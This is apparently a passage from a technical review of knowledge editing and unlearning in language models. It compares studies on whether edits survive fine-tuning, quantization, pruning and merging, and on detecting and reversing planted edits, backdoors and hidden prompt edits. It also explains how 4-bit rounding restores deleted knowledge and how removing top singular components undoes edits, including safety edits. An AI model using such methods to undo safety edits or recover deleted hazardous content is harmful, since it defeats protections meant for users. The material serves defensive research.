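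The survival condition may explain why Wen and Zhang saw a clearer benefit. In their first experiment, they froze every layer up to the threshold, including all those before the edit. The key k∗ and the matrix W′ stayed the same, so the edited layer still returned exactly v∗, and only changes in later layers could erase the edit. Cheng and colleagues froze layers 4 to 8 of Llama 2 but trained the layers before them, which could change the keys. Their paraphrase scores fit this account. With 1,000 edits to Llama 2, paraphrase success was 54.4% when they trained only the unedited layers and 61.0% when they trained only the edited ones.

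The studies also differ in that Wen and Zhang tested one edit at a time on GPT-2 XL, while Cheng and colleagues made 100 or 1,000 edits to larger models. Making many edits to Llama 2 and then training only the layers after layer 8 would show whether the keys are the reason.

### Training only the edited layers to remove edits

Someone who suspects malicious edits might try to erase them by training only the layers likely to contain them. Cheng and colleagues recommend this in the 2026 version of their paper and call the loss in task performance "modest". But in the conclusion of the 2025 version, they wrote that this approach does not help.

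The corrected results support the earlier conclusion. In three of the four tests, training all the layers removed more edits than training only the edited ones, and in the fourth neither removed any. Training only the edited layers also lowered the average task score by about 12 points on Llama 2 and by 23 to 27 points on GPT-J. Most of the drop on Llama 2 came from HellaSwag, which tests choosing the right ending for a passage. The HellaSwag score after 100 edits was 29.2% instead of 89.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning is the better way to remove edits, though it isn't reliable either.

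### Ways to protect edits

In Wen and Zhang's tests, models with more frozen layers needed more passes through the data to reach the same target. They warn that freezing also limits what the model can learn and becomes impossible once earlier edits occupy every layer. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, freezing only the edited layers lowered the average task score by 1 to 11 points. The smaller drops could be due to chance, since repeating the training with different random seeds changed average scores by about 4 to 5 points.

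**Restricting the weight change.** Cheng and colleagues suggest penalising changes to the hidden states in the edited layers during fine-tuning, or removing the part of each update that would affect the edits. For a single edit, the second idea means replacing D with

D(I − k∗k∗ᵀ / (k∗ᵀk∗))

where I is the identity matrix. The new matrix returns zero for k∗, so the edited value doesn't move. Rewordings remain exposed. Suppose D has rows (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3) in the two-dimensional example. Protecting the key (1, 0) removes the first column, but the rewording (0.8, 0.6) still moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.78, 0.62), and "Microsoft" wins.

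A developer could also protect the keys of several rewordings, but this leaves fewer directions for fine-tuning to use. Protecting ten independent keys for each of 1,000 edits would make 10,000 of the 14,336 directions in a Llama 3 8B layer unavailable. Changes in earlier layers could still move the keys out of the protected directions.

**Replaying the edits.** A developer can mix the edited facts, in several wordings, into the new training data. Whenever training weakens an edit, the loss on those examples rises and pushes the model back towards the new answer. Unlike the projection, this doesn't depend on the keys staying the same. Yang and colleagues succeeded by making repeated passes over all their edits, which suggests that replay would work. But neither Wen and Zhang nor Cheng and colleagues tested it, so its effect on task performance is unclear. Replay adds to the compute needed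 for training and, like Yang and colleagues' method, requires a full list of the edits.

**Making edits less sensitive to weight changes.** *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) introduces CoRSA, an editing method that looks for weights at which small changes do little harm. It minimises the highest loss within a small radius ρ of the current weights, rather than only the loss at those weights. In the two-dimensional example, this would mean making Apple's lead large enough to withstand any D up to size ρ. CoRSA is designed to make edits generalise and to handle many updates, and fine-tuning can move the weights much further than ρ.

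*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies the same principle when the model is first trained. Models pre-trained this way forgot less for a given amount of new learning during fine-tuning. Using higher learning rates in pre-training and shortening the final phase in which they are lowered had a similar effect. These results concern what a model learned in pre-training, so they don't show that later edits to such a model would last longer. Developers who start from someone else's pre-trained model also can't use these methods.

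The simplest solution is to fine-tune first and edit last. This also avoids the loss in performance that editing first can cause. In 122 of Cheng and colleagues' 144 comparisons, edited models did worse on the commonsense tasks after fine-tuning than unedited models with the same training. The average relative loss was 6.0% with LoRA, 6.9% with DoRA and 14.7% with full fine-tuning. The largest drop, from 79.9% to 36.1%, was on Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. It was probably due to a failed training run, because the score with 10,000 edits was 77.9%.

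Weight changes computed before fine-tuning may not fit the fine-tuned model, because its keys and values have changed. The developer has to compute k∗ and v∗ again, and the matrix C, which protects ordinary knowledge, may also be out of date. *Moir* (2026) updates C by estimating it from text generated by the current model instead of from a fixed source such as Wikipedia. The new estimate reflects changes from supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and takes about two hours per model to compute. The paper reports large-scale editing of OLMo-2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models without the usual damage to their other abilities.

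The developer has to edit again after every new round of fine-tuning, for every model built from the original. The developer can limit the work by retesting the old edits, including with reworded prompts, and redoing only those that failed.

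## Do edits and deletions survive compression and merging?

Edits often survive mild compression, but some compression methods destroy many of them. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can also bring deleted knowledge back. Merging edited models loses edits unless the merge accounts for how each party computed its changes.

Developers routinely compress and merge models without intending an attack. They quantize a model (store each weight in fewer bits) or prune it (set some weights to zero) to run it on cheaper hardware, and they merge models by combining their weights. Someone who downloads a model may do any of these without knowing that it contains an edit.

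### Edits in compressed models

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They wrote zsRE facts into the model 50 at a time, using MEMIT, LoRA or fine-tuning. They pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT, and quantized with GPTQ and AWQ. All four methods use sample text to decide which weights to remove or how to round them. That text is unlikely to mention the edited facts, so these methods don't specifically protect edits.

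The study has two measures of how well a pair of changes combines. Order-free error is the shortfall from a perfect score in the better of the two orders. Order sensitivity is the difference between the orders. If edit success is 95% in one order and 71% in the other, as with MEMIT and Wanda, the order-free error is 0.05 and the order sensitivity 0.24. (The formula printed in the paper takes the lower score instead of the higher one, but some of the results would then imply scores above 100%.)

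The table converts the two measures back into edit success and lists the better order first. The pruned models have lost 25% of their weights, and the quantized ones use 4 bits.

| Compression | Fine-tuning (%) | MEMIT (%) | LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda (pruning) | 99 / 96 | 95 / 71 | 95 / 87 |
| SparseGPT (pruning) | 99 / 96 | 91 / 87 | 86 / 85 |
| AWQ (quantization) | 99 / 95 | 93 / 92 | 100 / 92 |
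| GPTQ (quantization) | 79 / 43 | 84 / 81 | 58 / 21 |

AWQ preserved edits much better than GPTQ, including on paraphrases, where LoRA edits reached at best 74% with AWQ and 41% with GPTQ. Edit success fell steadily as more weights were pruned, and under quantization it fell most steeply between 4 and 2 bits.

Pruning first and editing afterwards generally worked better than the reverse. As the share of pruned weights rose, pruning after LoRA or fine-tuning destroyed edits much faster than pruning before. With quantization, editing first worked better for GPTQ, while quantizing first worked better for AWQ. Edits were still rounded when quantization came first, because most compressed models have to be decompressed for editing and Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed them again afterwards. Compressing first may help because the editor then computes its change for weights that have already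 lost the information compression removes.

None of this would show up on a general benchmark such as MMLU. In the better order, every combination in the table scored between 58% and 60%, and reversing the order changed scores by at most two points.

*Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) found that 4-bit and 8-bit quantization also usually lowers a model's recall of facts that nobody has edited, especially in smaller models, but the loss was never severe. General forgetting is therefore unlikely to explain the large losses under GPTQ.

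There is little other evidence on edits. According to *CACHE-UK* (2026), which proposes an editor for quantized models, nobody had evaluated the standard editors under quantization. That overlooks Kolbeinsson and colleagues' MEMIT results above, although they did not test ROME or AlphaEdit. Their results also cover only routine pruning. Removing deliberately chosen weights is far more destructive to edits. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) removed about 5% to 15% of an edited layer and restored the original answer for roughly 70% to 80% of unseen edits.

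### Edits and deletions in the same model

A developer may want to correct some facts and delete others in the same model. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that editing combines well with RMU, the unlearning method that disturbs hidden states. Edit success was at least 96% whether editing or unlearning came first, and accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed between 28% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The results hardly changed when RMU and MEMIT altered the same layers.

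Gradient difference was much less reliable, with edit success of 93% to 100% in the better order but 32% to 53% in the other. The worse order is probably editing first and then unlearning, because gradient difference trains half of the model's layers without protecting the edits. The edited facts were unrelated to the hazardous topics, so these tests don't show what happens when an edit and a deletion concern the same subject.

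### How rounding undoes a deletion

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, explain how quantization can restore deleted knowledge. Simple quantization replaces each weight w in a group with the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group. If the weights run from −1 to 1, the step is 1/8 = 0.125 with 4 bits and 1/128 ≈ 0.0078 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changed one weight from 0.26 to 0.29.

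| Precision | Original weight | Weight after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 8 bits | 0.258 | 0.289 |
| 4 bits | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With 4 bits, every weight from 0.1875 up to 0.3125 becomes 0.25, so any change within that range disappears. If this happens to nearly all the weights, the quantized unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantized original, which still has the knowledge.

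Small changes don't always disappear. A weight that moves from 0.30 to 0.32 crosses the boundary at 0.3125, so its rounded value rises from 0.25 to 0.375. If 100 weights are spread evenly between boundaries and each rises by 0.03, about 24 of them will cross one. Their rounded values rise by a total of 24 × 0.125 = 3, the same as the intended 100 × 0.03. A change spread over many weights can therefore survive rounding on average, as long as enough of them cross a boundary.

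Unlearning changes very few weights enough to alter their rounded values. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model before and after unlearning a set of news articles. The weights had changed by only 0.00003 on average. When each matrix was rounded to 4 bits with its own step size, 99.94% of the weights had the same rounded value as before. Only two or three weights in a row of 4,096 would then differ, so the effect on the output depends largely on chance. Practical quantizers often use smaller groups of weights and finer steps, but the share of rounded values that change can still be tiny. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that with two standard unlearning methods, fewer than 1% of the changed weights crossed a 4-bit boundary.

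### How much knowledge comes back

Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Four of the methods also trained the model to keep its other abilities. At full precision, models unlearned with these four retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, but after 4-bit quantization they retained 83%. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference.

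The table shows the results of one of the four methods on Harry Potter. The score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |

After quantization, the unlearned model scored 89% as high as the quantized original. The recovery is large, but such ratios can overstate it, because a model that has never seen a text still gets some of it right. On the news articles, one unlearned model scored 25.0 at 4 bits, which is 73% of the original's 34.2. A model trained without the articles scored 18.5, so the unlearned model's score was only about 41% of the way from 18.5 to 34.2.

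Quantization also restored abilities that unlearning had damaged by accident. With one method on the news articles, the score on questions about the deleted articles rose from 27.1 to 50.9, and the score on articles the model was meant to keep rose from 23.1 to 45.8. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) counts a rise as recovery of the deleted knowledge only if matched control questions don't improve by a similar amount. By that standard, much of this rise would not count. The rise still fits the rounding explanation, because rounding would undo the whole change, including its side effects. Whatever the cause, users of the quantized model can get the deleted material again.

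Later studies did not always find that quantization restored what had been deleted. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) tested the same six methods on the same two datasets, and 4-bit rounding mostly did not bring the text back. On Harry Potter, the method in the table above scored 0 at both precisions. Some of the study's other models had lost so little of the text that there was hardly anything to recover. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also saw little recovery when they combined RMU with 4-bit AWQ. Accuracy on hazardous questions was 27% or 28%, depending on which was applied first.

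Khan and Sohel (2026) found mixed results in *DurableUn*, although they warn that 4-bit quantization systematically restores deleted content. They trained a LoRA add-on to unlearn facts about fictitious authors. After unlearning by gradient ascent, simulated 4-bit rounding raised accuracy on the deleted facts from 2.8% to 26.2%. When they merged the add-on into the model and used a real 4-bit quantizer, accuracy fell from 7.0% to 1.4%. A real 8-bit quantizer instead raised it to 11.0%. A developer therefore can't tell from the number of bits alone whether a deletion will hold, and has to test the exact version users will get.

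### The price of larger changes

Unlearning methods deliberately make small changes to a model's weights, using low learning rates and extra training on other text, so that the model keeps its other abilities. Rounding the weights during compression can remove changes this small.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, uses a higher learning rate but trains only the parts of the model most involved in producing the deleted text. It lowered the 4-bit score for the Harry Potter method in the table from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the score on related knowledge the model was meant to keep, from 51.3 to 35.5. Combined with another method, SURE cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2, even at full precision.

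Mishra and Mehreen's method, QUAIL, adds a penalty whenever the unlearned model's raw scores for the next word are too close to the original model's. For each score, the penalty is

max(0, 0.5 − |z′ − z|)

where z is the original model's score and z′ the unlearned model's. The penalty disappears once the two differ by at least 0.5. Mishra and Mehreen argue that such a gap requires weight changes large enough to survive rounding, and they report that QUAIL substantially reduces recovery. Their results on the news articles don't support this.

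| Model | Text match, full precision | Text match, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.2 | 36.2 |
| Unlearned without QUAIL | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| QUAIL, best 4-bit result | 0.0 | 24.2 |
| QUAIL, setting the paper highlights | 26.1 | 35.0 |

At best, QUAIL made almost no difference after quantization. With the highlighted setting, the model retained much of the text even before quantization, and afterwards it retained nearly as much as the original model. The argument for QUAIL fails because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large difference in scores. Ordinary unlearning had already changed the model's output a great deal at full precision, yet rounding undid much of that change. QUAIL also requires extra computation, memory to store the original model's scores for every deleted example, and careful tuning for each dataset.

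Khan and Sohel trained deletions to withstand simulated 4-bit rounding. Their method kept accuracy on the deleted facts at about 4% after rounding, but accuracy on the facts the model was meant to keep fell from 52% to 4.5%. Resistance to quantization means little when the model has lost nearly everything it was tested on. With a weaker setting, accuracy was 32% on the facts to be kept and 28% on the deleted ones.

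Deletions may survive quantization better when the change is concentrated in fewer directions or layers. Abitante and colleagues unlearned with LoRA and merged the result into the model before quantizing it. With one method on Harry Potter, the model scored 0 on questions about the novels at both full precision and 4 bits. Its score on related knowledge at 4 bits was 50.3, compared with 44.1 for full fine-tuning. But on the news articles, the same method removed almost nothing. *Forgetting Only What Matters* makes larger changes in selected layers, and more of those changes cross a rounding boundary. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also reports that its deletions survive 4-bit quantization on both datasets.

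Another option is to leave the weights unchanged. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects the quantized model's hidden states while it runs, so rounding has no weight change to erase. But as with GRACE, removing the add-on brings the knowledge back.

### Merging edits from several parties

Hospitals or banks may want to add corrections to one shared model without showing them to each other. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) simulated this with ten parties that each made 500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL using AlphaEdit, and then combined the ten weight changes in several ways.

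| Method | Edit success (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 edits made in one place | 97.1 | 64.4 |
| Naive merge (CollabEdit's rule) | 79.7 | 60.2 |
| Plain average | 31.2 | 77.2 |
| Plain sum | 51.2 | 51.1 |
| FedAlphaEdit | 94.7 | 66.4 |

CollabEdit, an existing method, weights each party's change according to the keys it edited. It almost matched editing in one place when the edits were made with MEMIT (90.75% against 90.80%), but lost 17.4 percentage points when they were made with AlphaEdit. This loss grew with the number of parties, even though the total number of edits stayed the same. Edit success fell from 93.8% with two parties to 87.3% with five.

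A small example shows why merging is difficult. Suppose a party wants to raise a layer's output by 1 for a key of 1, and AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes has a weight of 0.25. The party's best update is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Now suppose two parties each make such an edit, with keys that are either the same or independent. If the keys are independent, neither edit affects the other.

| Merge | Shift with the same key | Shift for each independent key |
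|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Both edits made in one place | 0.89 | 0.8 |

Averaging two edits gives nearly the right result when they share the same key, but it halves each edit when they are independent. Adding them keeps independent edits at full strength but makes the change too large when the keys are the same. Real edits overlap to different degrees, so no single scaling factor suits them all.

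FedAlphaEdit solves this by undoing each party's division before it combines the updates. With the same key, it multiplies each 0.8 by 1.25 to get 1, adds the two results, and divides by the pooled total, 1 + 1 + 0.25. This gives 0.89, as if one party had made both edits. For matrices, the rule is

Δ = [Σ Δᵢ(PAᵢP + βI)] (Σ PAᵢP + βI)⁻¹

where Δᵢ is party i's update, Aᵢ is the sum of kkᵀ over its edited keys, P is AlphaEdit's projection and β is the weight of the penalty. CollabEdit's rule undoes the division that MEMIT uses, which differs from AlphaEdit's. The mismatch weakens the edits and also moves part of the merged change into directions that AlphaEdit is supposed to protect.

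The rule is exact only if all parties compute their keys from the same model state. When a party edits several layers in turn, each change alters the keys in the layers above, which probably explains most of the remaining 2.4-point gap. With edits to a single layer, the gap shrank to 0.1 points or less. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the naive merge lost only 4.8 points and FedAlphaEdit lost 1.9, so the loss from merging depends on the model.

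Each party has to send about 819 megabytes of key statistics for GPT-2 XL, and about 1.6 gigabytes for Qwen. The parties don't exchange the edits themselves, but the server can partly reconstruct the keys of a party's edits if that party has made only a few. Sugawara and Okada did not test larger models or contradictory edits.

FedAlphaEdit also depends on the models' editors sharing key statistics. Someone who downloads two edited models and averages their weights usually doesn't have these statistics, and plain averaging damaged edits the most in these tests. Averaging an unlearned model with one that still has the knowledge could also weaken the deletion, but Sugawara and Okada did not test unlearned models.

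## Can an edit be found and reversed from the weights alone?

Someone who has only the edited model can undo most single ROME edits by removing the strongest parts of the edited matrix. Working out which fact the edit changed is harder and usually requires practice edits on a related model. The same techniques also undo useful edits.

### Edits planted in downloaded models

Anyone can download an open model, edit it and share the result under a similar name. *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that model-sharing platforms don't verify what an uploader has changed. The paper reviews studies that used editing to plant false claims, make a model more biased, weaken its safety training or insert backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make the model behave as an attacker wants. The edited model otherwise works normally,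 so users may not notice. A useful patch can also contain harmful edits like these.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove planted backdoors or false facts. According to the same review, backdoors planted by one editing method survived fine-tuning. False facts survived it in some of Cheng and colleagues' tests but not in others.

If the original weights are available, restoring them is the simplest way to reverse an edit. But the uploader may have published only the edited model, perhaps after fine-tuning it for a new task.

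### How an edit stands out

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple components:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component is a rank-one matrix. The vectors uᵢ and vᵢ have length one, and the singular value σᵢ gives the component's strength. The components are ordered from strongest to weakest. For a key k, component i returns σᵢ(vᵢᵀk)uᵢ, so it responds to keys that point along vᵢ and shifts the layer's output along uᵢ.

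A ROME edit also adds a rank-one matrix, which is usually strong because the optimiser makes the new answer far more probable than an ordinary fact. Holmov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, the original answers had an average probability of 0.045 before editing, while the new answers averaged 0.87 after ROME edits.

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef and colleagues tested whether the strongest components of the edited matrix resemble the weight change made by the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the top component had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to that change. In Llama 3 8B, the edit was spread over several of the top components, and none had an average similarity above 0.37.

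One method for reversing an edit computes the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the edited weights and deletes the top few components. It needs no training and no information about the edited fact.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the target score for the Apple edit is 10 instead of 1, so that W′ has rows (0, 1) and (10, 0). The top component has a strength of 10 and contains only the Apple score. The other has a strength of 1 and contains what remains of the support for Microsoft. Deleting the top component removes the Apple edit and leaves rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

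With the original, weaker edit, W′ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both components have a strength of 1, so neither stands out as the edit.

### Removing the edit and restoring the answer

Youssef and colleagues tested the method on 310 ROME edits to CounterFact facts, made one at a time. They counted the original answer as restored if the model's next token matched the unedited model's. The table gives the best result for each model.

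| Model | Components deleted | Original answer restored (%) | Edited answer still given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

Deleting only the top component restored 87% of the original answers in GPT-2 XL, but only 5% in Llama 3. Someone without the original model can't tell how many components to delete for the best result, but for ROME edits, deleting 15 came within 1.3 percentage points of the best result on every model.

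Removing the edited answer works better than restoring the original one because an edit adds support for the new answer and removes support for the old one. In the two-dimensional example, the unedited layer gave the key (1, 0) a score of 1 for Microsoft. The edit reduced this to 0, and deleting the top component doesn't restore it. The layer then scores both companies at 0, so the rest of the model has to supply the answer. The deleted components can also contain some of the model's ordinary knowledge.

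The scoring is also strict, because a reversal counts as a failure if the first token of the answer differs from the original. After one reversal, GPT-2 XL called David Beckham a "footballer" instead of a "soccer player". Other answers changed in meaning. Llama 3 originally gave the musician Doug Paisley's country of citizenship as Canada, but after the reversal it gave the United States.

The reversed model was scored on whether it gave the same output as the unedited model, even when that output didn't answer the prompt. For example, when prompted about where someone died, the unedited model often continued with the person's age.

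The reversal also brought the rest of the model's predictions closer to the original. Youssef and colleagues measured this with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On the edited prompts, the divergence fell from 11.6 to 0.2 in GPT-J and from 9.0 to 1.5 in Qwen2.5. Deleting 15 components from Llama 3 after ROME edits did not lower its scores on six language and knowledge tests.

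### Other editors and many edits

MEMIT and AlphaEdit change several matrices, so Youssef and colleagues deleted components from all of them. The table shows the highest share of original answers they restored after a single edit, 1,000 edits in one batch, and 1,000 edits in batches of 100.

| Editor and model | One edit (%) | One batch of 1,000 (%) | Ten batches of 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 55 | 47 | 49 |
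| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 75 | 67 | – |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | – | 59 | 59 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64 | 63 | 62 |

Making many edits lowered the rates somewhat for MEMIT but hardly changed them for AlphaEdit. Applying the edits all at once or in stages made little difference.

Youssef and colleagues had to make much heavier cuts to reverse AlphaEdit's edits than ROME's. For a single edit in Llama 3, they had to delete 2,162 of the 4,096 components in each edited matrix. They suggest that AlphaEdit's projection keeps its edits out of the strongest components. With so much of each matrix gone, the original answer may come mainly from other layers. They also checked general abilities only after the much lighter cuts used for ROME.

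With MEND, deleting more components can restore fewer of the original answers. In GPT-J, deleting the top component restored 71% of them, but deleting the top two restored only 11%. Someone who doesn't know which editor an attacker used therefore can't rely on deleting the same number of components for every editor.

### Reading the new answer from the matrix

A user may also want to know what an attacker planted. To find this out, EditScope, a method from Youssef and colleagues, trains the model to output the new answer when it contains the edited matrix. The input is always the same five meaningless tokens, so the edited matrix is the only clue to the answer. Training changes one layer and leaves the edited matrix unchanged.

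They trained on 600 edited matrices with known new answers, covering 20 kinds of fact, and used another 100 to decide when to stop training. The table shows how often the method gave the right answer for new ROME edits.

| Model | Same kinds of fact (%) | New kinds of fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |

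EditScope also read more than 99% of MEND edits and 91% of MEMIT edits in Qwen2.5, but only 66% of MEMIT edits in Mistral. It read just 2% of AlphaEdit edits in GPT-2 XL and 3% in Llama 3.

The training data is a bigger obstacle than these figures suggest. Each of the 600 matrices was the clean matrix plus one edit, so making them the same way requires the clean model. Anyone who has the clean model can just copy the clean matrix back. An investigator without it would have to make the practice edits to the suspect model, so every training example would also contain the planted edit. Youssef and colleagues' tests don't show whether this works.

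Other clues are weaker. A simple classifier was trained on 50 edited matrices for each of 30 kinds of fact. It identified the right kind for 65% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 27% in Llama 3, compared with under 4% for guessing.

To tell whether a matrix contains an edit, Youssef and colleagues deleted its top components one after another and counted how many different continuations the model gave for ordinary text. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, at 1.84 against 1.36.

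Finding the edited subject is easier for someone with the weights from both before and after the edit. Under the ROME formula, every row of W′ − W is a multiple of (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, so anyone with an estimate of C can recover the direction of k∗.

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) uses the difference between the original and edited weights to test candidate names. An attacker puts each name into a generic sentence and checks whether its key lines up with the edited keys. The attacker doesn't need the exact editing prompt, because a subject's key in the first edited layer stays similar from one sentence to another. A developer who edits out someone's personal data and publishes both versions of the model could therefore reveal whose data it was.

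### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Deleting whole components undoes good edits along with bad ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to undo only chosen edits. They multiply each entry of the top components' vectors uᵢ and vᵢ by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1, then rescale each vector to its original length.

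For example, suppose two edits each add 10 to the Apple score, one for the key (1, 0) and one for the key (0, 1). Together they form a single component with strength 14.1 and v = (0.71, 0.71), so deleting it undoes both. Closing the gate on the first entry of v undoes only the first edit. Rescaling v then gives (0, 1), which increases the amount the second edit adds from 10 to 14.1.

Training the gates minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

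- The reference loss is the KL divergence between the gated model and a reference model on prompts about the chosen facts. The reference model is the edited model with its top components deleted, which stands in for the missing original.
- The intervention loss penalises changes to the layer's output at every token except the last token of the subject, where locate-then-edit methods write their edits.

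Neither loss uses the edits to be kept, because the user is assumed not to know them. The intervention loss protects them indirectly. In GPT-2 XL with ROME edits to CounterFact facts, removing this loss reduced the share of other edits kept from 74% to 23%, and removing rescaling reduced it to 61%.

Jiang and colleagues compared the gates with a simpler approach, re-editing, which uses AlphaEdit to write the reference model's answers back into the edited model. They made 100 edits and tried to undo 50 of them. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on reworded prompts. "Undone" means the next token matches the original model's, and "kept" means it matches the edited model's.

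| Edits | Undone: all top components deleted (%) | Undone: re-editing (%) | Undone: gates (%) | Kept: all top components deleted (%) | Kept: re-editing (%) | Kept: gates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 79 | 76 | 76 | 31 | 91 | 84 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 61 | 59 | 59 | 24 | 77 | 55 |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 51 | 51 | 50 | 35 | 79 | 57 |
| ROME, zsRE | 79 | 61 | 73 | 4 | 86 | 87 |
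| MEMIT, zsRE | 57 | 38 | 47 | 4 | 47 | 49 |
| AlphaEdit, zsRE | 44 | 40 | 41 | 11 | 46 | 49 |

On CounterFact, re-editing undid as many of the chosen edits as Jiang and colleagues' method and kept 7 to 22 percentage points more of the others, which contradicts their claim that their method preserves other edits better. On zsRE, their method undid more of the chosen edits in Llama 3 and kept slightly more of the others. Its advantage was clearer in GPT-2 XL, where it kept 77% of the other ROME edits on zsRE, compared with 47% for re-editing. Jiang and colleagues note that re-editing does more damage when several edits share a subject.

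The CounterFact figures also overstate how often edits were undone. The edited Llama 3 already agreed with the original model on 21% to 28% of the chosen facts, because some edits had no effect on the reworded prompts.

Undoing a single edit does less damage. With SimIE, another locate-then-edit method, 98.9% of the other 99 CounterFact edits in Llama 3 remained after re-editing, and 92.7% remained with the gates.

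Both approaches depend on the reference model, so they inherit its mistakes. They also require the user to know which facts to reverse.

### Detecting edited facts

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tests whether a classifier can supply that list by labelling each fact as edited or unedited. The classifier receives the last layer's hidden state at the end of a reworded prompt and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities.

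The training set had 126 labelled facts, half of them edited. The table shows F1 scores for GPT-J, which combine the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. On an unedited model, the score was 46% to 48%, about what guessing would give.

| Editor | zsRE (%) | CounterFact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 |
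| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 |

ROME edits are easy to detect because they greatly raise the new answer's probability. MALMEN edits, which lasted longest in most of Wen and Zhang's fine-tuning tests, are among the hardest to detect.

A user who suspects that a downloaded model has been edited usually has no labelled edits from it, but can make some in the model it came from and train a classifier on those. A classifier trained on ROME edits to GPT-2 XL scored 95% on edits to an instruction-tuned version, close to its 96.6% on GPT-2 XL itself. This approach still assumes that the user knows the editing method. It can also do poorly when the classifier was trained on a different kind of fact. For MALMEN, classifiers trained on zsRE edits scored only 26% and 7% on CounterFact edits in the two instruction-tuned models.

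False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than in these tests, where about half of the facts were edited. For ROME edits to CounterFact facts in GPT-J, the classifier caught 90% of the edited facts and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. If an attacker had changed one of 1,000 facts, a user who checked them all would get about 87 false alarms and at most one correct flag. The user also has to think of the planted fact before the classifier can check it.

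### Edits made only in the prompt

A company that hosts a model can change its answers without changing the weights by adding hidden text to each user's prompt. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, detected such edits from the ten highest next-token probabilities alone. They trained a classifier on 2,000 prompts, half of which contained an edit, and it reached F1 scores of 83% to 86% on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B.

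To reverse these edits, they trained special tokens that go between the hidden text and the user's question. Training pushes the model towards the answer it would give without the hidden text, and penalises changes to its answers when there is no hidden text. On average across the numbers of tokens tested, the tokens restored the original answer in 84% of cases on Llama 3.1, 81% on GPT-J and 67% on GPT-2 XL.

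These tokens are vectors that don't correspond to any word, so a user can't type them. The researchers also looked for real tokens that would restore the answers. They had some success on the two older models, where the marker that opens a new text often worked. On Llama 3.1, real tokens restored fewer than 1% of the answers.

The special tokens also changed 9% to 16% of answers to ordinary prompts, so it would be safer to use them only after detecting an edit. They don't distinguish a planted falsehood from a correct update in the prompt, so a token that makes the model ignore one could make it ignore the other.

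### Useful edits are just as reversible

These methods apply to beneficial edits as well as harmful ones. If a developer uses ROME to correct a fact or block a dangerous answer and then publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can delete the top components to try to reverse the edit.

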